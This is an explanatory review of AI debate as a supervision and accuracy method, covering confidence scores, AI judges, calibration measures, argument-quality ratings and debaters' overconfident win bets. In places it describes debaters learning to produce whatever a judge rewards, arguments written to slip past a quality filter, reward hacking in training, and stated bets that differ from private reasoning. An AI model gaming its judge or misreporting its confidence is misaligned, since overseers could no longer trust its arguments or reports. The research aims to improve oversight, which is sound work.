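# Self-Reported Confidence and AI Judges as Filters for Argument Quality in AI Debate

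## How debate systems work and where argument scores enter

AI debate is a set of methods in which language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, argue for and against a claim so that a person or another program can better decide whether to believe it. Some researchers study debate as a way to supervise models whose work a person cannot check directly. Others use it to get more accurate answers from existing models, on the theory that exchanging reasons exposes errors. In both cases, people shouldn't take every argument on trust, so designers add scores for how sure a model is of its answer, how strong an argument looks, or how likely a judge is to accept it. The usefulness of these scores depends partly on the debate system, and the systems differ considerably.

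### Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the best-known design. Two debaters see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction to favour, for example, whoever gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning. Irving and colleagues meant debate as a training method. Once a model has learned to win, it can answer the question directly, without a debate.

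Debate relies on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the paper's example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, recommend holiday destinations. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali because it is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the last remaining point, rather than compare every destination on all its merits. A debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and that path is evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters chose their best moves.

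To explore how much a weak judge could decide through debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a fast algorithm H, whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question q. Alone, H can solve the problems in the class P. If one model supplies an answer x for H to check, the pair can solve problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. The answer to q is yes if there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts. With an opponent who replies y, the answer is yes if there is an x such that H(q, x, y) accepts for every y. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For example, Alice might state how many primes lie below a huge number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count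 for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob identifies that half. Alice splits it again, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge tests. The result assumes perfect play and a judge that never errs, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy.

They also expected human time to run short, so they suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. Most experiments now use an AI judge. Debate rules also vary. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) assigned the debaters opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge had not read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had one model propose a solution and a critic agree or disagree with it.

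Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* to test whether the opponent in a debate contributes anything. In a consultancy, a single expert argues for one of two answers, the wrong one half the time, while the judge asks questions and then decides. They designed it as a worst case of training on human approval, in which a model that nobody can check may learn only to sound right. The consultant can write twice as much as a debater, so that the judge sees as much argument per round as in a debate. In their experiment, the experts were people who had read a story and the judges were people who had not. The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge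 in a consultancy.

Using consultancy as the baseline can make debate look better than it is, though. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, AI judges reached 76% accuracy with debate and only 54% with consultancy, but the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge who believes nearly every consultant will score close to 50% whatever the arguments are like, since half the consultants are wrong. Elasky and colleagues also worry that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not have given weakens the baseline. They prefer open consultancy, in which the model argues for its own solution.

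### Multi-agent debate

In multi-agent debate, copies of a model exchange solutions to a problem, with no winner and no need for a judge. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Each copy first solves the problem alone, then repeatedly reads the other copies' solutions and revises its own. In one example, about the gems in a treasure chest, one copy starts with 225 and another with 595. The first revises its answer to 560, then reads the other's reasoning again and settles on the correct 595. The copies almost always converge on one answer. With three copies and two rounds, a 2023 ChatGPT model got 81.8% of arithmetic problems right, compared with 67.0% for one copy alone and 69.0% for a majority vote without any exchange. On school mathematics, debate's lead over voting was smaller, 85% to 81%.

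Researchers disagree about whether the exchange itself produces the gains from debate. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, interpret the recent literature as showing that these gains are unstable and often come from pooling answers. *Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a possible explanation with a mathematical model in which each agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent adds its neighbours' answers to these counts. Under symmetric conditions, its expected belief in the right answer stays the same from one round to the next (a martingale). *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this with a model by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat the initial majority under other assumptions.

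Confidence scores can break the symmetry. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that if agents give more weight to more confident answers, the expected belief in the right answer rises every round. The proof depends on more confident answers being right more often on average, which has to be tested for each model and kind of question.

### Argument graphs

An argument graph replaces the conversation with a diagram and a calculation. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024), a model first writes arguments for and against a claim, and optionally further arguments for and against those. It then gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, which is the argument's strength before its supporters and attackers are considered. Finally, a fixed formula updates the scores, working inward from the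 outermost arguments to the claim. Strong support raises a score and strong attack lowers it.

One example is the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The model wrote a supporting argument, which it scored 0.85, and an attacking argument, which it scored 0.70. The formula gave the claim a final strength of 0.75, which is above the 0.5 threshold, so the system labelled it true. The same model had called the claim false when asked directly. The main attraction of the method is that a user who disagrees can change a score or add an argument and see how the result changes. But the formula takes the base scores as given, and in this system they come from the model that wrote the arguments. *ArgLLM-App* (2026), a later interactive version, also gets them by asking the model. The pipeline described in *MArgE* (2025) allows for a separate evaluator.

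### Where a score acts

The simplest use of a score is to discard arguments that fall below a threshold. In an argument graph, this is the extreme case of weighting, since an argument with a base score of zero and no supporters has no effect on the claim. Designers can also use a threshold to decide whether to debate a case at all. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), where models classify how the parts of a text support or attack one another, debating every case improved 249 predictions and worsened 236. Debating only the 14% of cases where the first model was least certain worked better, apparently because debate tended to worsen answers the first model was already confident in.

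Debate systems can also use scores to choose between drafts. Khan and colleagues had a debater write up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade. Like the judge, that model had not read the story, so it selected for what would convince a reader in the judge's position and could not select directly for truth.

After several judges or agents answer, a debate system can use scores to weight their votes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) pooled the verdicts of people who had read debates about unfamiliar technologies. Groups reached 62.5% accuracy by plain majority and 65.3% when each vote counted in proportion to the voter's confidence, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion.

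The same experiment shows how a score can be used to decide whether to trust a verdict. Without any filter, 61.3% of the individual human verdicts were correct. Keeping only verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of verdicts passed. The share of verdicts kept is the filter's coverage, and the accuracy among them is its selective accuracy. If the score is informative, a filter can gain selective accuracy by giving up coverage, so neither figure means much alone.

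Lastly, a score can serve as the reward that shapes a debater in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25, and training made the responses with higher rewards more likely. In 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched a version in which one side breaks its case into subclaims and the other assigns each a probability, so that a score becomes part of the debate itself. Unlike the other uses of a score, a reward changes the arguments being measured, because the debater learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

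### Who supplies the number

A score may come from the model that wrote the argument, from another model, or from a person. The model that wrote the argument can state its confidence in words ("I am 80% sure"), or the experimenter can read off the probability it assigned to each piece of text as it wrote. Multiplying those probabilities gives a score for the whole passage, but longer passages then tend to score lower. A hundred pieces at 0.9 each come to about 0.00003. Researchers therefore usually take the nth root for a passage of n pieces, which brings the score in this example back to 0.9. A true claim in unusual words also gets a low probability. Elahi and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the log probability that the model would give the same answer if the question were blank.

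Stated confidence and token probability can disagree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model may do well on one and badly on the other, and that users and other programs usually see only the text. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed models through tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

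Another model can score an argument by stating a number, by voting repeatedly, as Kenton and colleagues' judge did, or through its token probabilities, which Khan and colleagues used to choose between drafts. The difficulty with human judges is getting them to report an honest number. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Before the penalty, a judge who gives the correct answer 50% scores −1, and one who gives it 10% scores −3.3. A judge gets the best average score under this rule by reporting exactly what they believe.

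### Measuring how good a score is

If we know which arguments in a set are sound, we can measure a scorer's calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely its probabilities match the observed frequencies. About 80% of the arguments that a well-calibrated scorer rates at 0.8 should be sound. Discrimination is how well it ranks sound arguments above unsound ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values. A scorer can have either without the other. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model has no calibration error if it reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, but those scores can't be used to identify which answers are wrong.

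Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a number on calibration. Sort the cases into bins by score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of cases that were right, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share right in bin − average score in bin|

The answer depends somewhat on where one draws the bins. The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between each probability p and its outcome y, which is 1 for a sound argument and 0 for an unsound one:

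Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better, and a scorer that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often a randomly drawn right case has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that adding the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged, which they count as a weakness because users read the scores as probabilities. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for this same property, on the grounds that stated confidence is often on the wrong scale but may still rank answers well.

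An invented example shows why the difference matters for a filter. Two scorers rate the same six arguments, three sound and three unsound.

| Argument | Sound? | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| 2 | yes | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| 3 | yes | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 4 | no | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 5 | no | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 6 | no | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Scorer A is far too confident. Its average score is 0.92, but only half the arguments are sound. Scorer B's average is exactly 0.50. The measures below use five equal bins for ECE.

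| Measure | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Keep scores of 0.50 or more | coverage 100%, selective accuracy 50% | coverage 67%, selective accuracy 50% |
| Keep scores above 0.92 | coverage 50%, selective accuracy 100% | keeps nothing |

B looks clearly better than A on ECE and the Brier score. With a threshold of 0.50, A passes every argument, but at 0.92 it keeps the three sound arguments and drops the rest. No threshold separates sound from unsound arguments for B. At 0.50 it keeps two of each, and at 0.55 one of each.

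The Brier score hides this because it combines calibration error, resolution and uncertainty. *EpiCaR* (2026) mentions the standard decomposition, in which the score equals calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on the mix of cases and is 0.25 for both scorers. Resolution measures how much the share of sound arguments varies from one score to another. If each distinct score is treated as its own group, A's resolution is 0.25, the maximum here, and B's is zero. A's resolution therefore cancels its uncertainty, so its Brier score of 0.39 is entirely calibration error, which relabelling the scale can repair. B has almost no calibration error, and relabelling cannot separate its sound arguments from its unsound ones because each of its three scores covers one of each.

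This is an advantage for A only if someone has checked enough arguments to know where to set the threshold (six would be far too few) and the ranking holds up on new arguments. Choosing the best of several drafts requires only a ranking, but a weighted vote or an argument graph uses the scores themselves in a calculation, so A's inflated scores could distort the result. They could also cause errors when the cut-off is fixed in advance, like the 0.5 that Freedman and colleagues used for their final verdicts.

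Often nobody knows which arguments are sound, and the best one can do is compare one rater with another. For verdicts in categories, such as accept or reject, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. If each judge accepts half of 100 arguments and they agree on 80, chance alone would give 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.6. If each accepts 90 and they still agree on 80, chance would give 82%, and kappa falls slightly below zero. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings. It is the number of argument pairs that both raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Six arguments make 15 pairs, so 12 in the same order and 3 reversed give a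 tau of 0.6. Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

An AI judge's agreement with people is less informative when the people's own judgments are inconsistent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the best AI judge on one set of human-labelled comparisons reached a kappa of 0.753, well below the human ceiling of 0.920. On another set, the best judge reached only 0.620 but exceeded the human figure of 0.562.

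## What a score of argument quality can measure

Suppose a debate system gives an argument a score of 0.8. The score might be the probability that the argument's conclusion is true, or a measure of how well the premises support it. It might also be the probability that a particular judge will accept the conclusion after reading the argument, or that the argument's author will win the debate. These quantities are often correlated, so it is easy to measure one and draw conclusions about another.

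Truth, support, persuasiveness and winning depend on different things. A claim is true or false regardless of the argument given for it, so a score for truth should be the same for a good argument and a bad one with the same conclusion. Support depends on how the premises relate to the conclusion. Persuasiveness also depends on the reader, and winning depends on the opponent and the rules as well. A debater that bets on its own victory is therefore estimating something that nobody could work out from its argument alone.

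### Where the four meanings come apart

"All birds can fly, and penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is a valid argument because the conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise and the conclusion are false. Logicians call an argument sound only if it is valid and its premises are true. A scorer that checks only the inference would give this argument full marks, so anyone scoring how well an argument supports its conclusion has to decide whether to check the premises too.

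The argument "Smoking causes lung cancer, because my uncle smoked and died of it" has a true conclusion, but one death is very little evidence for it. A filter that selects arguments by how well they support their conclusions should drop this one. If nobody has offered a better argument, the reader loses a true claim.

A fallacy can be persuasive. For example, "Nine in ten people who took this remedy for a cold were well within two weeks" gives no reason to buy the remedy, because most colds clear up in that time anyway. The claim may persuade a shopper but not a doctor, so a persuasiveness score needs a named judge. Fallacies may also persuade AI judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that discussion among several AI judges made their judgments less robust, and suggests that one reason is that a judge with a dominant tone can win the others over with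 an appeal to authority or a hasty generalisation.

A good argument can also lose to a stronger one. A deductively sound argument can't lose on the merits, because its conclusion is true and no sound argument for the opposite exists. But most everyday arguments are defeasible, meaning that they give good reasons that further information can overturn. For example, "The library opens on Mondays, and today is Monday, so it is open" gives a good reason to believe the library is open, but it would probably lose to an opponent who knew that today is a public holiday.

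In real conversations, too, the quality of an argument doesn't always match the correctness of the listener's final answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an adviser. One participant kept a wrong answer despite an AI adviser's correct explanation. Another moved to the right answer because of a human adviser whose reasoning was mistaken.

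### The dimensions of argument quality

Computational argumentation is the field that builds programs to find, assess and write arguments. Its researchers usually break down argument quality using a taxonomy from *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017). The taxonomy draws on work from Aristotle onwards and has 15 dimensions: overall quality, three main dimensions, and eleven narrower ones.

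| Aspect | Main dimension | Narrower dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Cogency: the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it | local acceptability, local relevance, local sufficiency |
| Rhetorical | Effectiveness: the argument persuades its audience | credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Dialectical | Reasonableness: the argument helps to resolve the issue in a way its audience can accept | global acceptability, global relevance, global sufficiency |

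"Local" here means within the argument, and "global" within the wider discussion. For example, an argument is locally sufficient if its premises give enough support to make the conclusion rational, and globally sufficient if it answers foreseeable objections.

Cogency is close to support, and effectiveness is close to persuasiveness. None of the 15 dimensions measures whether the conclusion is true. The taxonomy judges even premises by their acceptability, meaning whether they are rationally worthy of belief, because their truth is often unclear. Wachsmuth and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an argument against the death penalty: everyone has an inalienable right to life, even murderers, and execution violates it. The argument is clear and its logic seems sound, but some readers will reject the first premise, and others will think that a different consideration should decide the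 debate.

Argument strength is missing from the taxonomy because Wachsmuth and colleagues found its meaning too unclear. They cite the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who asked whether a strong argument is one that persuades its audience or one that ought to. Researchers have used the word both ways. Persing and Ng, who scored the strength of student essays, defined it by how many readers an essay would persuade, whereas some theorists mean how well the premises support the conclusion. A model's rating of "strength" from 0 to 1 could reflect either meaning if the prompt doesn't define the word.

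### How far people agree

To see whether people could apply the taxonomy, Wachsmuth and colleagues had three annotators with research backgrounds rate 320 short texts from online debate portals. Each text received a score of 1, 2 or 3 on every dimension. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but also handles more than two raters and ordered scales:

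alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha measures agreement between raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In a pilot with seven raters and simple guidelines, alpha was at most 0.22 on any dimension. The team then rewrote the guidelines. In the main study, which had three annotators, alpha for the pair that agreed most on each dimension ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. All three annotators gave the same score between 17% and 45% of the time, depending on the dimension.

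Wachsmuth and colleagues nevertheless consider the ratings suitable for testing automatic scorers, partly because at least two of the three annotators agreed on 87.5% to 98% of texts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because three people who each picked one of three scores at random would produce a majority 78% of the time.

The annotators may also have had trouble keeping the dimensions separate. Their scores for cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81. This could be because cogent arguments persuade better, as the theory predicts, or because raters who like an argument score it higher on every dimension. The correlation alone doesn't show which.

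Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, gave the same texts and simplified definitions to students with no training in the field. The students' alpha for overall quality was 0.41, close to the three experts' 0.44. But where more than three students had rated a text, the researchers kept only the three ratings that agreed best. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, restored all the students' ratings, added ratings by paid workers from a crowdsourcing site, and got 0.23.

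| Raters (Krippendorff's alpha) | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Students | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Crowd workers | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Experts and students together | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| All three groups | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Experts agree with one another more than members of the other groups do, but pooling experts with students lowers agreement below that of either group alone. On a second set of 538 arguments, the experts' alpha for overall quality was only 0.25.

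These figures make it hard to treat human ratings as the correct answer. Romberg and colleagues calculated that a model that perfectly predicted the experts' average ratings would miss the students' average rating of overall quality by 0.69 points, on a scale only two points wide. So a scorer can be right or badly wrong about the same arguments depending on whose ratings it is tested against. They conclude that argument quality has no single ground truth and that researchers should publish individual ratings and model the differences between raters. Of the 103 datasets they reviewed, only 24 included individual ratings, and the creators of three had excluded annotators for disagreeing with the others.

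Some of the disagreement is presumably error, and Romberg and colleagues do not try to separate it from real differences of view. They point out that the experts who disagreed had helped to write the taxonomy, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood the definitions. The ratings are still useful, because the experts were unanimous on the overall quality of 134 of the 304 texts that they all considered arguments, and a scorer that fails on those has a real problem. Human ratings are much weaker evidence about arguments in the middle of the quality range, where a filter's threshold is likely to fall.

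### When persuasion and rated quality disagree

If people can't agree on quality, a designer might prefer to measure an argument's effect on a judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured both in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* and got opposite answers. They started from the claim behind debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Earlier experiments treated a debater with the wrong answer as the liar. But a debater lies only if it disbelieves what it says, and one that believes the wrong answer may defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the right one.

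Carro and colleagues therefore measured the models' beliefs first. They collected 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models answered each question five times, and the team took each model's most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped those on which any model changed its answer, which left 145. This tests consistency, and the team calls it a relatively weak measure of belief.

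The four models then debated one another: o3 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. A less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. In the main format, both sides wrote at the same time, for three turns of about 200 words. Every pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, and the judge read each debate in both orders.

The results went into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to rank players. The chance that a debater with rating E₁ beats one with rating E₂ is

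p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

The ratings were +110.7 for o3, +12.9 for Claude, −35.3 for GPT-4o and −88.3 for Gemini. The formula gives o3 a 76% chance of beating Gemini and a 64% chance of beating Claude. It actually won 80% and 61% of the time. A debater's chance of winning therefore changes considerably with the opponent. It also changes with the speaking order. In a second format, where one side replied to the other within each round, the judge favoured whoever spoke second in nearly every pairing.

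To isolate the effect of belief, Carro and colleagues treated each model as two competitors, one arguing for what the model believed and one arguing against it. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their beliefs. In the second format, o3 was about 100 points ahead of Claude overall, but the two were about equally strong when each argued for its own beliefs. The pattern also appeared in consultancy. But the significance tests for the debates compared the models with each other, so they don't show how reliable the effect of belief is.

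For the second measure, another model, GPT-5-chat, compared pairs of arguments that the same debater had written on the same question, one for its belief and one against. GPT-5-chat did not know which was which. It more often picked the argument against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). When asked to pick the less attacking argument, it chose the one against belief 46.4% of the time (p = 0.0027), so it rated arguments against belief as slightly more aggressive.

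Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and leads people to tell longer, more elaborate stories, which may look like better arguments. They are unsure whether this applies to language models, and the experiment does not test it.

Another possibility is that the judge shared the debaters' beliefs. Its verdicts depended heavily on which side was being defended. Whoever was arguing, it chose the same side of a given question in 84.5% of its verdicts in the main format, 85.9% in the second and 77.7% in consultancy. A judge that flipped a coin would average about 58%, 61% and 64%, because there are only 24, 12 and 8 verdicts per question and one side usually gets a few more by luck.

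Debaters who argue for what they believe may appear to do better because they are defending the side the judge already preferred, and the design makes this explanation hard to rule out. If two debaters hold opposite beliefs, either both argue for what they believe or both argue against it. A debater arguing for its belief can therefore face one arguing against its belief only when the two models agree about the question. Those are also the questions on which a third model, the judge, is most likely to agree with them.

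Two independent studies found evidence of such preferences in AI judges. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, tested judges on 27,756 persuasive arguments. The judges gave higher scores to claims that matched their trained beliefs, even when told to judge only the rhetoric, and a bare assertion on the side a judge favoured could beat a well-crafted argument for the other side. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, used questions on which people disagree and found that the rate of ties depended on which model judged the debate and hardly at all on which models debated.

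GPT-5-chat preferred the insincere arguments in the pairwise ratings, which shared beliefs don't explain. If it had favoured arguments that matched its beliefs, and its beliefs resembled the debaters', it should have preferred the sincere ones. One possible explanation is that the unpopular side of a moral question takes more work to defend. A debater can defend refusing a bribe in a sentence, but to defend taking one it has to find examples and attack the obvious objection. On this account, the difference comes from the position argued rather than the debater's belief. Researchers could test this by finding questions on which two models disagree and comparing the believer's and the disbeliever's arguments for the same side.

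The two measures also involved different tasks. GPT-5-chat rated single arguments on named qualities, while Haiku was instructed to decide which debater was more convincing and which position was right. Haiku's verdict thus combined persuasion with truth, so Haiku could reasonably vote against an argument it judged clear and well supported.

The experiment shows that a filter based on GPT-5-chat's ratings and one based on Haiku's verdicts would have tended to favour opposite sets of arguments. Because both measures came from AI judges, the experiment can't show whether people would be persuaded by the same arguments or would rate them the same way. It also can't show which measure is the better guide to truth, because the questions have no agreed answers.

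### The argument for filtering by quality

Designers who filter arguments by quality reason that quality can be scored and that better arguments favour the truth, so keeping high-scoring arguments favours the truth. This reasoning works only if "quality" means the same thing in each step. Otherwise, a designer might validate a scorer against human ratings of cogency, cite evidence that persuasive debaters tend to be right, and end up filtering on a score for which neither finding holds.

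Scoring argument quality requires a scorer that gives the same argument similar scores on different occasions, and a reference that shows what those scores measure. Agreement among AI judges is not enough. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) describes an entry to a competition in which models debate using retrieved evidence. One of the scores, Quality, covered factual accuracy, support from evidence, valid reasoning and usefulness in the debate. The consensus of AI judges differed from the official results more on Quality than on any other score. The judges could agree that a response looked convincing without checking whether the evidence supported it. Scoring the four criteria separately would at least let a designer find out which one the judges are getting wrong.

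Whether better arguments favour the truth depends on the setting. Khan and colleagues found evidence that they do in debates about stories, where the most persuasive debaters had a greater advantage when defending the correct answer. Jones and colleagues found little sign that arguing for the truth helped in four experiments where people discussed questions about physics, probability and logic with a single adviser. It helped only when the person was already very confident in their answer. When participants received no feedback, an AI that had argued for the wrong answer in every earlier conversation persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always argued for the right answer.

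Having an opponent may explain some of the difference. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested AI judges on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. A single adviser raised their accuracy when right and lowered it sharply when confidently wrong. Their accuracy was more stable with two debaters, although it still depended on who spoke first and how capable the debaters were. So the premise looks safer for arguments that have survived a reply than for arguments scored on their own.

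It also fails if a model can write equally good cases for both sides. When Radharapu and colleagues had AI judges score opposing answers one at a time, the judges often gave two well-argued answers the same score. Those scores may have been fair assessments of the writing, but they could not help anyone choose between the answers.

The conclusion needs more than a tendency for good arguments to be true. Let t be the share of arguments with true conclusions before filtering, a the share of those that pass the filter, and b the share of the others that pass. The share of true conclusions among the arguments that remain is

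t × a ÷ (t × a + (1 − t) × b)

If half the arguments have true conclusions, and the filter passes 60% of those (a) and 50% of the rest (b), the share with true conclusions rises only from 50% to 54.5%. If a and b are equal, the share stays the same, however well the filter recognises good writing. If b is larger, the share falls. A designer has to estimate both rates on questions with known answers, using arguments like those the system will receive, because b may be much higher for arguments that debaters write to get past the filter than for arguments by people who had never heard of it.

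Even a filter with a favourable ratio can mislead on a particular question, because it removes individual arguments, while the reader has to choose between claims. Suppose three arguments for a true claim score 0.6 each and one argument for its denial scores 0.9. A threshold of 0.7 leaves the reader with only the argument for the false claim. Keeping the best argument from each side would prevent this, but the reader would still have to decide which side is right.

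## How well debaters predict their own success

A debater can see its whole case and, by the later rounds, the opponent's replies. If it could use these to estimate its chance of winning accurately, a debate system could drop weak cases before they reached a judge. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) asked debaters for such estimates in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* and found that they were much too high.

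### The betting experiment

Prasad and Nguyen had ten models argue for and against six policy motions. Each debate ran for three rounds, and after every speech each debater estimated its chance of winning as a number from 0 to 100. They call these numbers bets, although the debaters staked nothing. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, date from early 2025 or before.

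In the main condition, two different models debated and kept their bets private. In the other three conditions, a model debated a copy of itself.

| Condition | Average bet after the first speech | Average bet after the third speech |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Identical copies | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Identical copies, told that their chance of winning was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
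| Identical copies that could see each other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, each side put its own chance of winning at 75% or more. Letting copies of the same model see each other's bets barely changed the averages, so there is little sign that they raised their bets to intimidate an opponent.

The debaters also wrote private reasoning alongside their bets, and the confidence expressed there sometimes differed from the bet. We can't tell from a mismatch which of the two is closer to the model's real estimate, if it has one. A designer therefore can't assume that a bet summarises the reasoning, or check the bet simply by reading that reasoning.

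### Why the average should be 50%

We don't need to know who won these debates to see that the bets were too high. Each debate has one winner, so if one side's chance of winning is q, the other's is 1 − q. The average of the two is

(q + (1 − q)) ÷ 2 = 1/2

The q cancels, so the two bets should average 50 however unequal the debaters are. If a model has a 90% chance against a weak opponent, it should bet 90 and the opponent should bet 10. In debates between different models, the average bet was therefore 22.9 points too high after the first speech and 33.3 points too high after the third.

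This only works if the average includes both sides of every debate, because a survey of only the best teams at a tournament could reasonably find an average well above 50%.

The rise in confidence during the debate is also a mistake. A debater has good reason to become more confident if its opponent's rebuttal is weak, but then the opponent should become less confident. The average over both sides should still be 50% after each round, whatever the speeches contain. The copies that were told the odds started at an average of exactly 50% and then drifted away from it. Starting there isn't evidence of good judgment, because a model can get 50% by copying the number from its instructions.

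### Can both sides reasonably expect to win?

Prasad and Nguyen call it a "logical impossibility" for both debaters to bet 75% or more on winning the same debate. Two debaters with the same information can't both be right to bet that much, but here each had read its own latest speech and not the other side's.

Suppose each debater writes a strong speech half the time and a weak one half the time, independently of its opponent. A strong speech always beats a weak one, and speeches of equal strength are equally likely to win. A debater that has just written a strong speech has a 75% chance of winning, because half the time it faces a weak speech and always wins, and half the time it faces a strong one and has an even chance. In the quarter of debates where both speeches are strong, both sides are right to bet 75%. The average bet is still 50%, because debaters with weak speeches bet 25%.

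Over the long run, well-calibrated debaters could both bet 75% or more in at most a third of debates. When both sides bet that high, one of them must lose, but well-calibrated debaters win at least three quarters of all the bets they make at that level. So for every debate with two high bets, there must be at least two others where only one side bets high and that side wins. Two such debates bring the total to three wins from four high bets.

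Both debaters bet high in 37 of the experiment's 60 debates. Even if one side had bet high and won in all of the other 23, the debaters would have won 60 of 97 high bets, or 62%. Prasad and Nguyen are therefore right that the models were overconfident, but the proof is how often both sides bet high, since a single such debate wouldn't be enough to show it.

### What the average leaves out

Bets can work as a filter only if debaters that bet more also do better. The average bet doesn't show whether they do, because the bets can all be far too high and still rank the debaters correctly.

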